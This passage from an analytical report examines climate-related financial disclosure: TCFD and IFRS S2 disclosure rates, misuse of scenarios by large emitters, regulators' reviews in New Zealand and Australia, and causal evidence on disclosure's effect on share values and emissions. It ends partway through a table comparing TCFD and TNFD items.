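In the TCFD's last report, 58% of companies met at least five items in fiscal 2022, up from 18% in 2020, and 4% met all eleven. A year later, the IFRS Foundation's figure for at least five items was 44%. That is lower than the TCFD's figure, but disclosure increased within the IFRS Foundation's own sample, where the share meeting at least five items was up from 38% and the rate for each of the eleven items rose.

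The two organisations used the same software but published different figures for the same year, 58% and 38%, because they chose different companies. The TCFD's 1,365 companies came from a list it drew up in 2020, which included only non-financial companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, banks with at least $10 billion in assets and insurers with at least $1 billion. It also required annual reports in English going back to 2017.

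The TCFD also ran the software on a wider sample of 3,110 companies of all sizes. For fiscal 2022, companies disclosed an average of 5.3 items in the main sample and about 3.6 in the wider one, going by the averages for each industry. The IFRS Foundation's 3,814 companies averaged about 3.7 in the same year.

The IFRS Foundation reports that companies disclosed an average of 5.1 items in 2022 and 5.2 in 2023, almost identical to the TCFD's 5.3. But its 2023 rates for the eleven items add up to an average of only 4.25. The 5.2 figure makes sense if it leaves out the 18% of companies that disclosed nothing, since 4.25 divided by 0.82 is 5.2. The TCFD's average includes such companies, so the two averages may not be comparable.

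The TCFD attributes the lower rates in its wider sample to company size. In its main sample, companies with a market value of at least $12.3 billion disclosed 6.7 items on average, and those worth less than $3.2 billion disclosed 3.9. Size explains the IFRS Foundation's figures less well. More than half of the companies in its report were in the top size band, compared with a third of the TCFD's, and those companies averaged only 4.6 items in 2023.

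Location probably matters too. Companies in Asia and Oceania make up 46% of the IFRS Foundation's sample and disclosed an average of 3.6 items, while companies in Asia Pacific make up only about 20% of the TCFD's main sample. The TCFD's companies had also been publishing in English for longer, so they may have had more practice.

Earlier TCFD status reports can't be used to determine the longer trend because they relied on different software. The TCFD warned readers not to compare results from those reports with those in its last report.

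### What companies tell CDP

CDP, a charity that collects environmental data from companies by questionnaire, reports much higher figures. It based its climate questions on IFRS S2 in 2024. CDP's *Scaling the Standard 2026* (2026) covers the answers that 10,413 companies gave in 2025. Of these companies, 88% answered every governance question, 83% every risk management question and 31% every metrics question. Overall, 87% answered at least 80% of the questions based on IFRS S2.

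Questionnaires get higher disclosure rates partly because they list each question, and companies know that a blank will be obvious. When a company writes its own report, it has to decide to include the information and word it in a way the software recognises. Its lawyers may also be more nervous about a statement in a financial filing than about a survey answer.

The companies also differ. CDP's percentages cover only companies that agreed to fill in its questionnaire, while the IFRS Foundation's sample includes companies whether or not they disclosed anything.

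The gap can be large, as it is for scenario analysis. CDP's *Scaling the Standard* reports that, in the previous year's data, half of the companies answered at least half of the questions on using scenarios to assess their resilience. The software found a resilience disclosure at about one company in ten. Some companies may tell CDP about their analysis without publishing it in a report, but answering half of the questions is also a fairly weak test.

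The two counts also rank the pillars differently. Companies disclose metrics and targets most often in published reports, but metrics is the part of CDP's questionnaire they complete least often, mostly because the two counts use different thresholds. The software credits a company for the emissions item if it publishes its emissions, whereas CDP's 31% covers only companies that answered every metrics question. The Financial Stability Board's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023) notes that IFRS S2 also asks for more than the TCFD did, including industry-based metrics and, for financial firms, more about the emissions they finance.

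Companies tend to start their metrics disclosures early but finish them late. They can complete the governance and risk management disclosures sooner because describing a procedure does not require measuring anything. AI companies could well follow the same pattern, fully describing their committees and review processes long before they report full measurements of risk. A count that weighted every item equally would make such a company look more open than it is.

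CDP Türkiye's *Türkiye’s and the World’s Alignment with Global Reporting Standards* reports that the share of companies with complete answers on risk management also rose, by 25 percentage points in a year, to 58% in the 2024 data. CDP takes this as a sign that companies are disclosing more about their processes. But 2024 was the first year of the new questions, and part of the rise probably comes from companies getting used to the form.

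### More disclosure and better information

Michael Bloomberg called the TCFD's work "an unequivocal success" in his letter introducing its last report. In the same report, the TCFD expressed concern that too few companies were disclosing information useful for decisions, especially about the effect of climate change on their business. The counts are compatible with both statements, because they show that many more companies address the TCFD's subjects than in 2020 but can't show whether investors learn much from the disclosures.

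The TCFD also surveyed investors, and asset managers said their main difficulty with climate reporting was insufficient information from the companies they invest in. Of these managers, 62% pointed to public companies in particular, whose disclosure rates had been rising. Most respondents already supported the TCFD's approach, so general hostility to climate reporting is unlikely to explain the complaint.

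The software also can't check whether a statement is true. It can find a paragraph about board oversight but can't check whether the board ever discussed climate. It could also count a bare statement that the company's strategy is resilient in a 2°C scenario the same as a full scenario analysis, so even the 11% may include companies that reveal very little. Someone would have to read the scenario disclosures to find out how many.

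More recent surveys are narrower and suggest uneven progress. Mondaq's *Climate disclosure at a crossroads* (2025) covers 217 companies in Canada's main share index and reports no clear increase in climate reporting between 2024 and 2025. Eco-Business' *Asia-Pacific's biggest companies are reporting on climate ahead of the rules* reports that the region's largest listed companies have often adopted the new standards before any rule required it, but few can estimate the financial cost of climate change.

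## Close readings of what companies' climate scenarios say

Reviewers who closely read companies' scenario disclosures often find that companies name a well-known scenario but leave out the information readers need to check their claims. Most of these reviews cover a few dozen companies, far fewer than the 3,814 in the IFRS Foundation's count. But the reviewers assessed what companies said about their scenarios, which the software could not do.

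### How large emitters misuse scenarios

The most detailed criticism comes from the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a group that helps investors press companies with high emissions. *The (mis)use of scenarios in fossil fuel and industry climate disclosures* (Lafleur and Pelz, 2024) examined some of the world's largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. Lafleur and Pelz presented the results to a conference of climate modellers in November 2024, and ACCR published a summary in March 2025.

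Lafleur and Pelz started from the "carbon majors", the 122 largest producers of these four products. Investor-owned companies account for almost a quarter of the group's emissions, and the sample covers more than half of that share. Lafleur and Pelz read the sampled companies' climate disclosures to see whether the companies used scenarios to claim that their plans fit the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and aim for 1.5°C. The scenarios came from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together. Lafleur and Pelz identified seven kinds of misuse among the companies that used such scenarios.

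| What the company did | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Left out how much carbon capture or removal the scenario needs after 2050 | 93% |
| Used scenarios at least two years old | 67% |
| Merged separate pathways into a range | 47% |
| Combined figures from incompatible scenarios | 40% |
| Left out a scenario's likelihood, peak temperature or long-term temperature | 40% |
| Matched a target to a scenario without showing the path to the target | 33% |
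| Compared a path for one industry with a path for the whole economy | 27% |

A scenario can include a lot of fossil fuel use before 2050 and still end at 1.5°C of warming if it assumes that people will later remove huge amounts of CO2 from the air. An oil company that cites such a scenario's oil demand for 2040 without mentioning the removal omits the assumption that makes that demand compatible with 1.5°C.

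Old scenarios are a problem because they assume emission cuts that never happened. The world has since used up more of the CO2 it could emit, so a company following an old path would now have to cut emissions faster than that path shows to meet the same temperature goal. One example is a 2022 company report that relied on scenarios from before 2018. Still, a two-year limit is strict. Lafleur and Pelz also ask modellers to start giving scenarios expiry dates, which suggests companies had no agreed date to use.

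Merging pathways is harder to spot. Suppose two scenarios both keep warming to 2°C, and both allow 40 units of CO2 over two decades.

| | 2030s | 2040s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario with early cuts | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Scenario with late cuts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Top of the merged range | 30 | 18 | 48 |

A company that merges the two scenarios would show a band from 22 to 30 in the 2030s and from 10 to 18 in the 2040s, and label it "2°C". A plan that follows the top of the band stays inside it in both decades but emits 20% more over the two decades than either scenario. High emissions in the 2030s are compatible with 2°C only if very low emissions follow, and the band does not show this condition.

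The same thing happens when companies combine figures for different fuels. One scenario might allow a lot of gas and little oil, and another the reverse. If a gas producer cites the first and an oil producer the second, both will appear to fit a 2°C world, although neither scenario allows for both companies' output. An investor with shares in both would underestimate the risk that some of their reserves will never be sold.

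Targets raise a similar problem, since warming depends on total emissions over time. Two companies with the same emissions could each promise to halve them by 2040. If one cuts steadily and the other waits until 2039, the second will emit more in total while meeting the same target.

ACCR isn't neutral, since it took the Australian oil and gas producer Santos to court over Santos's net-zero plans and discloses that its members and staff may own shares in the companies it discusses. However, most of its checks are easy to repeat. Anyone with a company's report can see how old its scenarios are or whether it mentions carbon removal after 2050. Deciding whether two scenarios are incompatible takes more expertise.

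The percentages are much harder to reproduce. ACCR's summary describes the sample by its share of emissions, without naming the companies or explaining how it decided what counted as misuse. All seven percentages would fit a sample of only 15 companies, with 14 making the most common mistake and 4 the least common. If the sample was that size, reclassifying one company would change a rate by about seven percentage points. The results are good evidence that these mistakes are common among very large emitters, but they can't establish which mistakes are more common than others, such as whether merging pathways is more common than using incompatible figures.

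Some of the companies had held a "Say on Climate" vote, which lets shareholders vote on climate plans. Lafleur and Pelz found that these companies were more likely to mention scenarios, and concluded that the votes encouraged misuse as well as use. Their conclusion is plausible, but some of the misuse is inevitable when more companies mention scenarios, because only companies that mention them can misuse them.

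Academic researchers reached a similar conclusion about oil companies' own scenarios. Dunning's *Fossil fuel companies' projections won't meet Paris Agreement climate goals* describes a study led by the research organisation Climate Analytics, which found that scenarios from BP, Shell and Equinor were incompatible with the agreement. According to Gas Outlook's *IOCs' climate scenarios lack consistency*, one Equinor scenario and Shell's Sky scenarios all allow more than 700 billion tonnes of CO2, but only Shell claims to reach 1.5°C. So a company's temperature label is not a reliable guide to how much CO2 its scenario allows.

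### What regulators found when scenario analysis became compulsory

If voluntary disclosures are this weak, the obvious remedy is to require companies to do scenario analysis and specify which scenarios they must include. Britain, New Zealand and Australia have each partly done this.

Britain applied the TCFD's recommendations to companies with a premium listing, the category with the strictest listing rules, for financial years starting in January 2021 or later. Charnock's study for the Financial Reporting Council, the accounting regulator, describes practice as this rule was coming in. The research team reviewed 487 reports from companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies, and found only 39 companies with fairly extensive scenario disclosures. Many interviewees said that existing or expected disclosure rules were a key reason for doing the analysis. The rules therefore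 seem to have prompted some real work inside companies, but the interviews don't show how good the resulting disclosures were.

New Zealand was one of the first countries to make climate reporting mandatory. Its rules require companies to analyse at least three climate scenarios, including one with 1.5°C of warming and one with 3°C or more. The Financial Markets Authority (FMA), which enforces the rules, reviewed 70 of the first statements. It reported in *Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) that the statements generally met its expectations but that almost all needed improvement somewhere.

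Some companies explained how they had built their scenarios but said little about the results of testing their business against them. Others described how each future unfolds in only one or two sentences, or not at all. Some listed assumptions about a future year without explaining how the world got there. Many companies had started from public or industry scenarios, and it was not always clear what they had changed.

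The FMA also suspected that some companies thought of the 1.5°C scenario as low risk, the 3°C scenario as high risk, and the third as in between. This gets transition risk backwards, because the 1.5°C scenario may well have the highest carbon price. New Zealand required every company to consider a demanding scenario by prescribing temperatures, but this could not ensure that they all recognized its risks.

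The FMA does not say how many companies made each mistake, so its review can't be used to rank them or to compare New Zealand with other countries. It then reviewed 39 more first-year statements and, in its *Climate-related Disclosures* (2025), reported broadly the same problems. One new example was companies using only the average of several climate models. If some models project much less rain and others much more, the average may be slightly more rain, and the company will miss the risk of drought. Using the average could make these companies look safer, just as using the edge of a range could for the oil companies in ACCR's study, so in both cases readers need to see the separate projections.

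Disclosures improved somewhat in the second year. The FMA's *2026 Climate-related Disclosures Insights Report* (2026) covers 62 statements and describes clearer reports, better emissions figures and better explanations of governance and risk management. Reporting on physical risk was still weak, and scenario analysis was not among the improvements the FMA highlighted. According to the law firm Chapman Tripp's *Climate-related disclosures* (2026), some companies merely said that they had done their scenario analysis as described in the previous year's statement. The government has proposed to exempt fund managers and raise the size threshold for listed companies, so fewer organisations may have to report.

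Australia offers a rough comparison of reports before and after a mandate. Its law requires at least two scenarios, one that limits warming to 1.5°C and one in which warming goes well beyond 2°C. Before the first mandatory reports were due, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) reviewed voluntary disclosures, most of which followed the TCFD. ASIC's *Reporting and audit update issue 1* criticised their scenario analysis for giving too little detail about assumptions. The law blog Regulation Tomorrow notes that the sample was small.

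ASIC (2026) then reviewed some of the first mandatory reports and found that their information was more extensive, better and more consistent than in the voluntary ones. But the assumptions were still not always clear. Some companies had reported losses from extreme weather in earlier years, yet did not identify a similar future risk or did not disclose one. Others added disclaimers telling readers not to rely on the report for investment decisions, although the purpose of the report is to inform those decisions. According to *Insurers face gaps in climate metrics* (Cueto, 2026), ASIC had reviewed 40 reports by September and again found that quality had improved while forward-looking disclosure lagged.

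Australian companies seem to have treated the two required scenarios as a minimum. The law firm Mallesons' *Mandatory Sustainability Reporting in Practice* (2026) covers 23 of the first reports. Of these companies, 57% used more than two scenarios, and one used seven. Most drew on well-known public sources, with 83% referring to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and 57% to the central banks' NGFS scenarios. This should make the reports easier to compare than if every company wrote its own scenarios.

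But comparison is still difficult, partly because companies don't agree on what "long term" means. *Finity flags inconsistencies in first mandatory climate reports* (Libatique, 2026) describes a review of 26 reports by the actuarial firm Finity, which found that some companies stopped at five years while others looked 25 years ahead. A company that stops at five years could include a scenario of severe warming and learn almost nothing from it, because most of the damage would come later. Australia set the temperatures but, much like the TCFD, left time horizons to each company's planning cycle.

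The Australian evidence makes it likely that mandates improve disclosure, but it is weaker than an experiment. ASIC didn't publish quality scores, looked at only a sample each time, and didn't say whether both samples included the same companies. Companies might also have improved with practice, without a law. Prescribed scenarios have a narrower benefit. They stop a company from leaving out the future it finds most awkward, which IFRS S2 alone would allow. But regulators in both countries kept finding gaps in the assumptions behind the scenarios, and specifying a temperature does little to fix those.

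### What language models found

Reading reports by hand is slow, so some researchers have used language models to cover hundreds of companies. The best-known attempt is *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022) by Julia Bingler and colleagues. The study examined reports from 2015 to 2020 by 818 companies that had publicly supported the TCFD, according to *Evaluating TCFD Reporting* (2022) by Auzepy, Lenz and colleagues.

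Bingler and colleagues used a model called ClimateBERT to assign paragraphs to the four pillars, then measured each pillar's share of each company's reporting. They found that companies wrote mainly about governance and risk management, the two pillars the researchers considered least material. They concluded that companies were picking the easy topics and that disclosure should be compulsory.

The accusation of cherry-picking is open to doubt. The TCFD exempted governance and risk management from its materiality test, so a company that concentrated on those two pillars may have been following the TCFD's guidance. In the TCFD's own count for 2020, far more companies disclosed the metrics they used than disclosed any one of the three risk management items, which also weighs against the accusation as it applies to risk management.

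The two results can both be right because Bingler and colleagues measured the share of text, while the TCFD counted companies with at least one matching paragraph. A company that spent six pages on its committees and procedures and half a page on its emissions would look evasive in the first study and fairly complete in the second. Length isn't a good measure of a passage's value, since an emissions figure takes up very little space.

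Auzepy and colleagues also cite Ding, Liu and Chang (2022), who analysed 140 reports from TCFD supporters and found that companies with higher emissions disclosed more about strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, but not about governance. This is roughly what one would expect if companies disclosed more where they had more at stake, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that they all avoid difficult subjects.

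Auzepy and colleagues collected 3,335 reports that 188 TCFD-supporting banks had published between 2010 and 2021, and wrote 14 labels for topics such as board oversight and the use of climate scenarios. Unlike Bingler's model, which learned from examples that people had labelled, their "zero-shot" model estimates the probability that a passage matches a label without any training on that label. It gives a probability for each label, so a passage can match several.

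Coverage of climate strategy and of climate metrics and targets grew especially fast, reaching average probabilities of 22% and 20% in 2021. Within the strategy pillar, however, banks seemed less likely to write explicitly about scenario models or about their lending to and investment in carbon-intensive industries. This is consistent with the IFRS Foundation's later finding that 11% of companies disclosed resilience. Totals for a whole pillar can therefore mislead, because a bank can write a great deal about climate strategy in general without discussing its loans to coal companies.

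The study's main weakness is its assumption that a higher probability indicates better disclosure. A bare statement that a bank had used climate scenario analysis would probably match a scenario label very well, while a paragraph working through the effect of a $140 carbon price on loan losses might match less well if it used more technical words. The researchers also removed tables and graphs, where many banks would put their numbers.

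A classifier like this can identify the topics companies write about, but it can't detect whether a scenario is out of date or whether two pathways are compatible. Finding the mistakes in ACCR's list requires comparing the company's report with the original scenario. More recent language models may be able to do this, but Mallesons, which used an AI tool to help process the Australian reports in 2026, found that the reports varied so much that people still had to check the results.

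### What companies can say in their defence

The FMA noted that scenario analysis was new to most of the companies it supervises, so thin narratives in a first report are not strong evidence that a company wants to hide something. Inexperience is a poor excuse for the oil industry, though, since Shell has used scenarios since the early 1970s. It also becomes a weaker excuse each year, particularly for a company that refers readers back to last year's analysis.

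Companies also give commercial sensitivity as a reason for withholding details, but it doesn't explain most of the missing information. When the companies in Mallesons' sample explained why they had not provided figures, 61% of the reasons were about uncertainty in measurement, 19% about poor data and only 7% about commercial sensitivity. Most of the omissions in ACCR's list have even less to do with secrecy, because the carbon removal in a public scenario is not confidential. Concern about competitors is sometimes reasonable. For example, a cement maker that revealed how much of a carbon price it could pass on would give its rivals and customers information about its pricing.

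Fear of being sued is probably a better explanation. In February 2026, in ACCR's case against Santos, an Australian judge confirmed that a net-zero plan can count as a statement about the future, for which a company needs reasonable grounds. ACCR has appealed. Mallesons has noticed companies replacing "targets" with "ambitions", and Woodside, another Australian oil and gas producer, calls its net-zero goal an "aspiration". When some investors asked for a stronger word, Woodside replied that the softer one avoided misleading people about how hard the goal would be. Companies have some reason to be careful, but they could also protect themselves by publishing their assumptions and explaining how uncertain they are, which would keep readers informed.

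A company may also have done much better analysis than it published. According to Libatique, Finity found that most companies in its review had done detailed quantitative work for separate business units and regions but published only high-level summaries. Finity had helped several of them prepare their disclosures, so it had seen some of this work firsthand, but it also had a commercial reason to speak well of its clients' analysis. If Finity is right, the requirement to do scenario analysis may have helped managers more than it helped investors.

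None of the regulators' reviews shows how often this happens. ASIC's was a desktop review, and the FMA did not ask for companies' underlying records, so the FMA could not say whether companies' statements matched what they did. The FMA plans to examine such records more routinely for financial years starting in 2026 or later. Until someone examines them, investors can't tell a company that has done careful work and kept it private from one that has done very little.

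## Whether disclosure changed share values or company conduct

According to O'Dwyer and Unerman, the TCFD expected disclosure to work in two steps. Better information would let investors price climate risk, and the resulting shift of money would push managers to deal with it. The evidence for the first step is mixed and mostly correlational. The evidence that disclosure can change company conduct is stronger, but it comes from a British emissions-reporting rule that predates the TCFD.

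### What scenario analysis is worth to investors

*Are climate scenario analysis disclosures valued by investors?* (Ding, Jona and colleagues, 2025) used the answers that listed US companies voluntarily gave CDP from 2018 to 2022. It found that companies that did scenario analysis had higher market valuations. Potter, a co-author, summarises the other results in a short article, *Beyond Disclosure*. The premium was larger for companies that used the analysis to inform their strategy, and companies that treated it as exploratory or a low priority did not get the same response. Investors also tended to favour quantitative analysis, but only where the company was able to do it properly. Potter does not give the size of these effects.

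Potter concludes that investors reward companies that seem to take climate risk seriously. That may be right, but if well-run companies tend to have higher values and are also more likely to do scenario analysis, the companies that do it would be worth more on average even if it had no effect on value.

| | Well-run companies ($12bn each) | Other companies ($10bn each) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
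| Did scenario analysis | 80 | 20 | $11.6bn |
| Did not | 20 | 80 | $10.4bn |

The companies that did scenario analysis are worth 12% more on average, although the analysis added nothing to the value of any of them. This is the problem of self-selection. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the accounts, such as size and debt, but they can't easily adjust for good management. Highly valued companies could also be more likely to do the analysis because they can more easily afford a team to write scenarios.

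In *TCFD Reporting*, Demers, Hendrikse and Metzner (2024) studied 5,454 companies in 26 advanced economies that CDP had asked to fill in its questionnaire. Companies were more likely to disclose climate risks if they were larger, had more institutional shareholders or had a sustainability committee on the board. Answering the questionnaire was not reliably linked to market value. Some versions of the analysis showed a link, but it did not hold under reasonable changes, including an adjustment for observable differences between companies that answered and those that did not.

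This doesn't refute the result on scenario analysis, because filling in a questionnaire is much less demanding than testing a strategy. But it shows that a premium for disclosure can easily depend on the statistical model used.

Demers and her co-authors found that companies that answered CDP's questionnaire had narrower bid-ask spreads. The spread is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, and it tends to widen when they fear that someone else knows more than they do. A narrower spread therefore suggests that investors learned something from the answers. The result did not hold in Japan or the United States, which somewhat weakens the argument that the American scenario premium arose because investors learned from CDP answers.

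Companies that listed more transition risks were also worth less, especially if the risks concerned regulation, lawsuits or reputation. The number of physical risks made no difference, possibly because companies can insure against some of them and investors can diversify. Again, the disclosure may not be the cause, since investors would know that a coal producer faces regulatory risk without reading its answers to a questionnaire.

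### Investors mostly ignore the money figures

The TCFD wanted companies to estimate what climate change would cost or earn them. In *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Brié, Demers, Hendrikse and Metzner describe their study of a global sample of voluntary estimates. On average, companies put their climate risks at about 5% of their assets and their opportunities at about 10.5%. Despite their size, neither figure had any overall link to the company's value or its bid-ask spread.

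Poor data is one possible reason. Some companies gave the same dollar figure for several different risks, and others entered placeholders such as "1" or "100". The researchers judged 42% of the figures to be low quality or not adequately supported by the company's explanation. But when they dropped the worst figures, the rest still had no link to value.

Timing seems to matter more. Companies were worth less if they reported costs from physical risks that they considered imminent, or from transition risks that they considered likely. The researchers conclude that investors give no weight to the other risks companies report. Investors thus appear to dismiss risks because they seem far off, which the TCFD had warned companies not to do.

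Investors may be wrong to mostly ignore companies' estimates of their climate opportunities. Companies that reported larger opportunities went on to earn more green revenue, at least in Europe and in Asia and Oceania, so the estimates contained information that share prices mostly did not reflect. A literature review for New Zealand's standard setter, the XRB, also concluded that markets price climate risks but probably misprice them.

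### Studies of TCFD adoption

*Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework*, by Hejrani, compares the 2011 to 2023 annual financial filings of US companies that supported the TCFD with those of companies that did not. After 2017, supporters wrote significantly more than non-supporters about governance, strategy and risk management. The two groups did not differ significantly on metrics, probably because many companies already had to report their emissions or did so under older schemes.

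This partly answers the charge of "cheap talk" from Bingler and colleagues, who found that supporters' disclosure rose by only about 2% after 2017. They had no comparison group of non-supporters, so they could not tell how much of that rise was due to the TCFD. Hejrani's results also varied by industry. Supporters in finance disclosed about twice as much as other financial firms, while supporters in energy disclosed slightly less than non-supporters.

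Hejrani then looked at share prices in the three days around each filing. When TCFD supporters increased their climate disclosure, their shares tended to do better than expected given the wider market. The same was true of increases in governance and strategy disclosure alone. Non-supporters' shares showed no such pattern.

A three-day window leaves less time for unrelated news to affect the result than the year-end values Demers used. But a financial filing contains much besides climate information, and a company that expands its climate section may also have good news about its business. Hejrani treats the launch of the TCFD as a natural experiment, but that label is too strong because companies chose whether to support it.

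The two sets of results may both be right because they concern different documents. Hejrani notes that CDP's questionnaire runs to more than 100 pages and that companies can restrict who sees their answers. Investors may focus on the annual filing and neglect the questionnaire, which would support the TCFD's decision to ask for climate information in financial filings. *Climate Disclosure in Financial Statements* also offers some support, since it found that disclosures in audited accounts matched companies' real exposure to climate change better than the largely voluntary disclosures elsewhere.

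International evidence is harder to interpret. In *From Words to Wealth*, Ding, Shen and Zhang (2025) searched more than 200,000 annual reports from 26 countries for language matching the TCFD's recommendations. They found that investors could have earned a risk-adjusted return of at least 5% a year by trading on differences in disclosure. High later returns don't show that disclosure raised share values at the time. Investors may have undervalued the companies that disclosed more, or wanted compensation for a risk that the risk adjustment missed.

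A compulsory rule partly avoids the self-selection problem, because companies do not choose whether it applies to them. In *Mandatory TCFD Disclosure and Corporate Financial Performance* (2025), Prashant Gupta and co-authors studied Britain's TCFD mandate by comparing changes in the profitability of non-financial firms. They found that the mandate increased returns on assets and equity, especially at larger firms.

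This is the most direct test of the TCFD as a requirement, but its result is open to doubt. The mandate began in 2021, when companies of different sizes and industries may have been recovering from the pandemic at different speeds. It is also hard to see how writing a climate report would raise profits so quickly. Even if it did, higher profits wouldn't show whether a company had become safer or reduced its emissions.

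### Why heavier emitters disclose more

Self-selection doesn't always make disclosure look good. In *Carbon Emissions and TCFD Aligned Climate-Related Information Disclosures*, Ding, Liu and Chang (2022) built a vocabulary from the reports of TCFD supporters and measured how closely other companies' reports matched it. They studied listed companies in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2010 to 2018. Heavier emitters tended to disclose more, especially in carbon-intensive industries such as energy, materials and utilities.

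The study explains this mainly by legitimacy theory, which holds that companies criticized for their conduct disclose more to protect their public image. It can't fully separate this explanation from the simpler one that heavy emitters have more climate risk to report.

Either way, a simple comparison of companies would show that those with the most climate disclosure also had the highest emissions. That correlation would not show that disclosure causes pollution, and the American data may likewise not show that scenario analysis raises share prices. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers need a case in which something other than the company's own choice determined who disclosed.

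### The British emissions rule

In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to a measure of activity such as sales. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared 24 companies subject to the rule with about 100 listed companies from other EU countries, and estimated that the rule reduced emissions by about 8%.

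The study used difference-in-differences. Suppose the British companies cut their emissions by 13% after the rule and the comparison companies cut theirs by 5%. Fuel prices, technology and EU policy affected both groups, so the 5% is a reasonable guess at what the British companies would have done anyway. The remaining 8 percentage points are the estimated effect of the rule.

The estimate is valid only if the two groups' emissions would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the rule. The gap between them was stable in the three years before it. The match isn't perfect, because four or more years before the rule, the British companies' emissions were somewhat higher relative to the others'.

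The data are unusually good because factories in the EU's carbon market already had to report their emissions every year, with outside verification. The researchers added up the emissions from each company's sites from 2009 to 2018, so they could compare figures measured in the same way before and after the rule. They left out power stations because Britain raised the carbon price for electricity producers in the same year as the rule.

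The emissions of individual sites were also already public, and more than two-thirds of the British companies had been reporting to CDP. For these direct emissions, the rule only put a company's total where its shareholders, customers and employees could easily find it. The researchers call this a "pillory" effect. They cite a similar result for American mines, where safety improved after companies had to include their already public safety records in their financial reports.

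Cutting emissions does not seem to have cost the companies much. Neither their gross margins nor their production costs changed significantly relative to the comparison group. Companies with many sites, several lines of business and a large share of emissions abroad made smaller cuts.

There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on the 8%, a figure that also appears in arguments for AI reporting:

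- The effect faded. British companies emitted less in the first two years, but then the two groups converged. An EU law that extended non-financial reporting from 2017 might explain some of the later convergence, but the gap had begun to close before then.
- The size depends on the researchers' choices. Using a shorter period before the rule lowered some estimates to about 5%, while treating all plant closures as effects of the rule raised them to about 25%. The May 2020 draft, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, put the cut at 14–18% and found that production costs rose by 9%. It used a different comparison group, which included unlisted British companies.
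- All 24 companies subject to the rule were British, so another event that affected only British listed companies could have produced the same result. The researchers looked for one and found none, but they acknowledge that they can't rule it out.
- The figures cover direct emissions from regulated sites in Europe. A company that closed its own boiler and bought electricity instead would appear to have cut its emissions, even if a power station burned the fuel for it.

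Other researchers have reached broadly the same conclusion with different data. According to Downar and colleagues, Jouvenot and Krueger (2020) and Grewal (2021) found that the British rule reduced emissions, and Tomar (2019) found that emissions fell after large American plants had to report them. Grewal estimated a larger reduction for companies that started with high emissions. Compulsory emissions reporting therefore probably reduces emissions, at least for a time, though the size of the reduction is uncertain.

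The British rule may also have affected share values. *Carbon disclosure, greenhouse gas emissions and market value of FTSE 350 firms* found that the rule raised the market value of companies that had already disclosed voluntarily and lowered the value of those that had not. Companies had chosen whether to disclose before the rule, so self-selection is again a problem.

### Which parts of the TCFD model have causal support

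Emissions disclosure is the only TCFD item with good causal evidence behind it, and the British rule requiring it came two years before the FSB set up the TCFD. That rule also required companies to describe their strategy and main risks, but not how the board oversaw climate risk or how the strategy would fare in a 2°C scenario. The researchers accept that the rule's wider environmental requirements may have contributed to the cut in emissions, but the result is mainly evidence for compulsory measurement. Hejrani found no significant difference between TCFD supporters and other companies on the metrics pillar, which includes emissions, so the TCFD probably had the least effect on the part of its model with the best evidence.

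The evidence for scenario analysis is correlational. The premium that Ding, Jona and colleagues found is encouraging, particularly because it was larger where the analysis informed strategy, but it doesn't show that an average company would gain from being required to do the same. Estimates of financial impact mostly show no such correlation. TCFD supporters write more about governance and risk management, and share prices have risen with governance disclosure, but none of these studies shows that describing a committee or a procedure made a company manage its risks better. The profitability study tests the TCFD mandate as a whole, so it can't show which of the four pillars mattered.

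More disclosure could even do harm. *When climate-risk disclosures reduce green investment and welfare* (Banerjee and Prokopev, 2025) models a company that cares about its share price and must decide whether to adopt a costly green project. In the model, revealing more about how green the project is makes the company less likely to adopt it. This result is theoretical, and the British evidence on emissions points the other way. But because more information could have this effect, claims that disclosure is beneficial need evidence.

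Emissions are also unusually easy to report. They have a common unit, an agreed boundary and outside verifiers, and Downar and colleagues note that most other environmental and social topics lack such a framework. AI developers have no common unit, like the tonne of CO2, for reporting the risk their models pose. The British result would apply best to things AI companies can count consistently and outsiders can check.

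New Zealand may offer a better test of the full TCFD model. If the government goes ahead with raising the size threshold for listed companies, some would no longer have to report, through no choice of their own. Researchers could then compare them with slightly larger companies that still have to.

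## The four pillars applied to nature and social issues

Two newer taskforces have applied the TCFD's structure to other subjects, which gives some evidence of how well it works outside climate. The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) began work in 2021 and published its recommendations in September 2023. They cover land, oceans, fresh water and the atmosphere, except for greenhouse gas emissions, which the TNFD left to the TCFD. The Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures (TISFD) started in early 2025 and has published only a draft so far. Nature is probably the better guide for AI, because companies have been reporting on it for longer and it has no single unit of measurement.

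### How eleven items became fourteen

The TNFD kept the four pillars and incorporated all eleven climate items. The table shortens the wording in *Recommendations of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* (2023).

| Pillar | Climate item (TCFD) | Nature item (TNFD) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | a: board oversight | A: board oversight |
| Governance | b: management's role | B: management's role |
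| Governance | None | C: human rights policies and engagement with Indigenous Peoples, local communities and other affected people |
| Strategy | a: risks and opportunities | A: risks, opportunities, dependencies and impacts |
| Strategy | b: effect on the business | B: effect on the business and its value chain, and any transition plan |
| Strategy | c: resilience under different scenarios, including 2°C or lower | C: resilience under different scenarios, with none specified |
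| Strategy | None | D: locations of assets and activities in priority places |
| Risk management (TNFD: risk and impact management) | a: identifying risks | A(i): identifying nature-related issues in its own operations |
| Risk and impact management | None | A(ii): identifying them in its value chain |
| Risk and impact management | b: managing risks | B: managing nature-related issues |
| Risk and impact management | c: fit with overall risk management | C: fit with overall risk management |
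| Metrics and targets | a: measures of risks and opportunities | A: measures of risks and opportunities |
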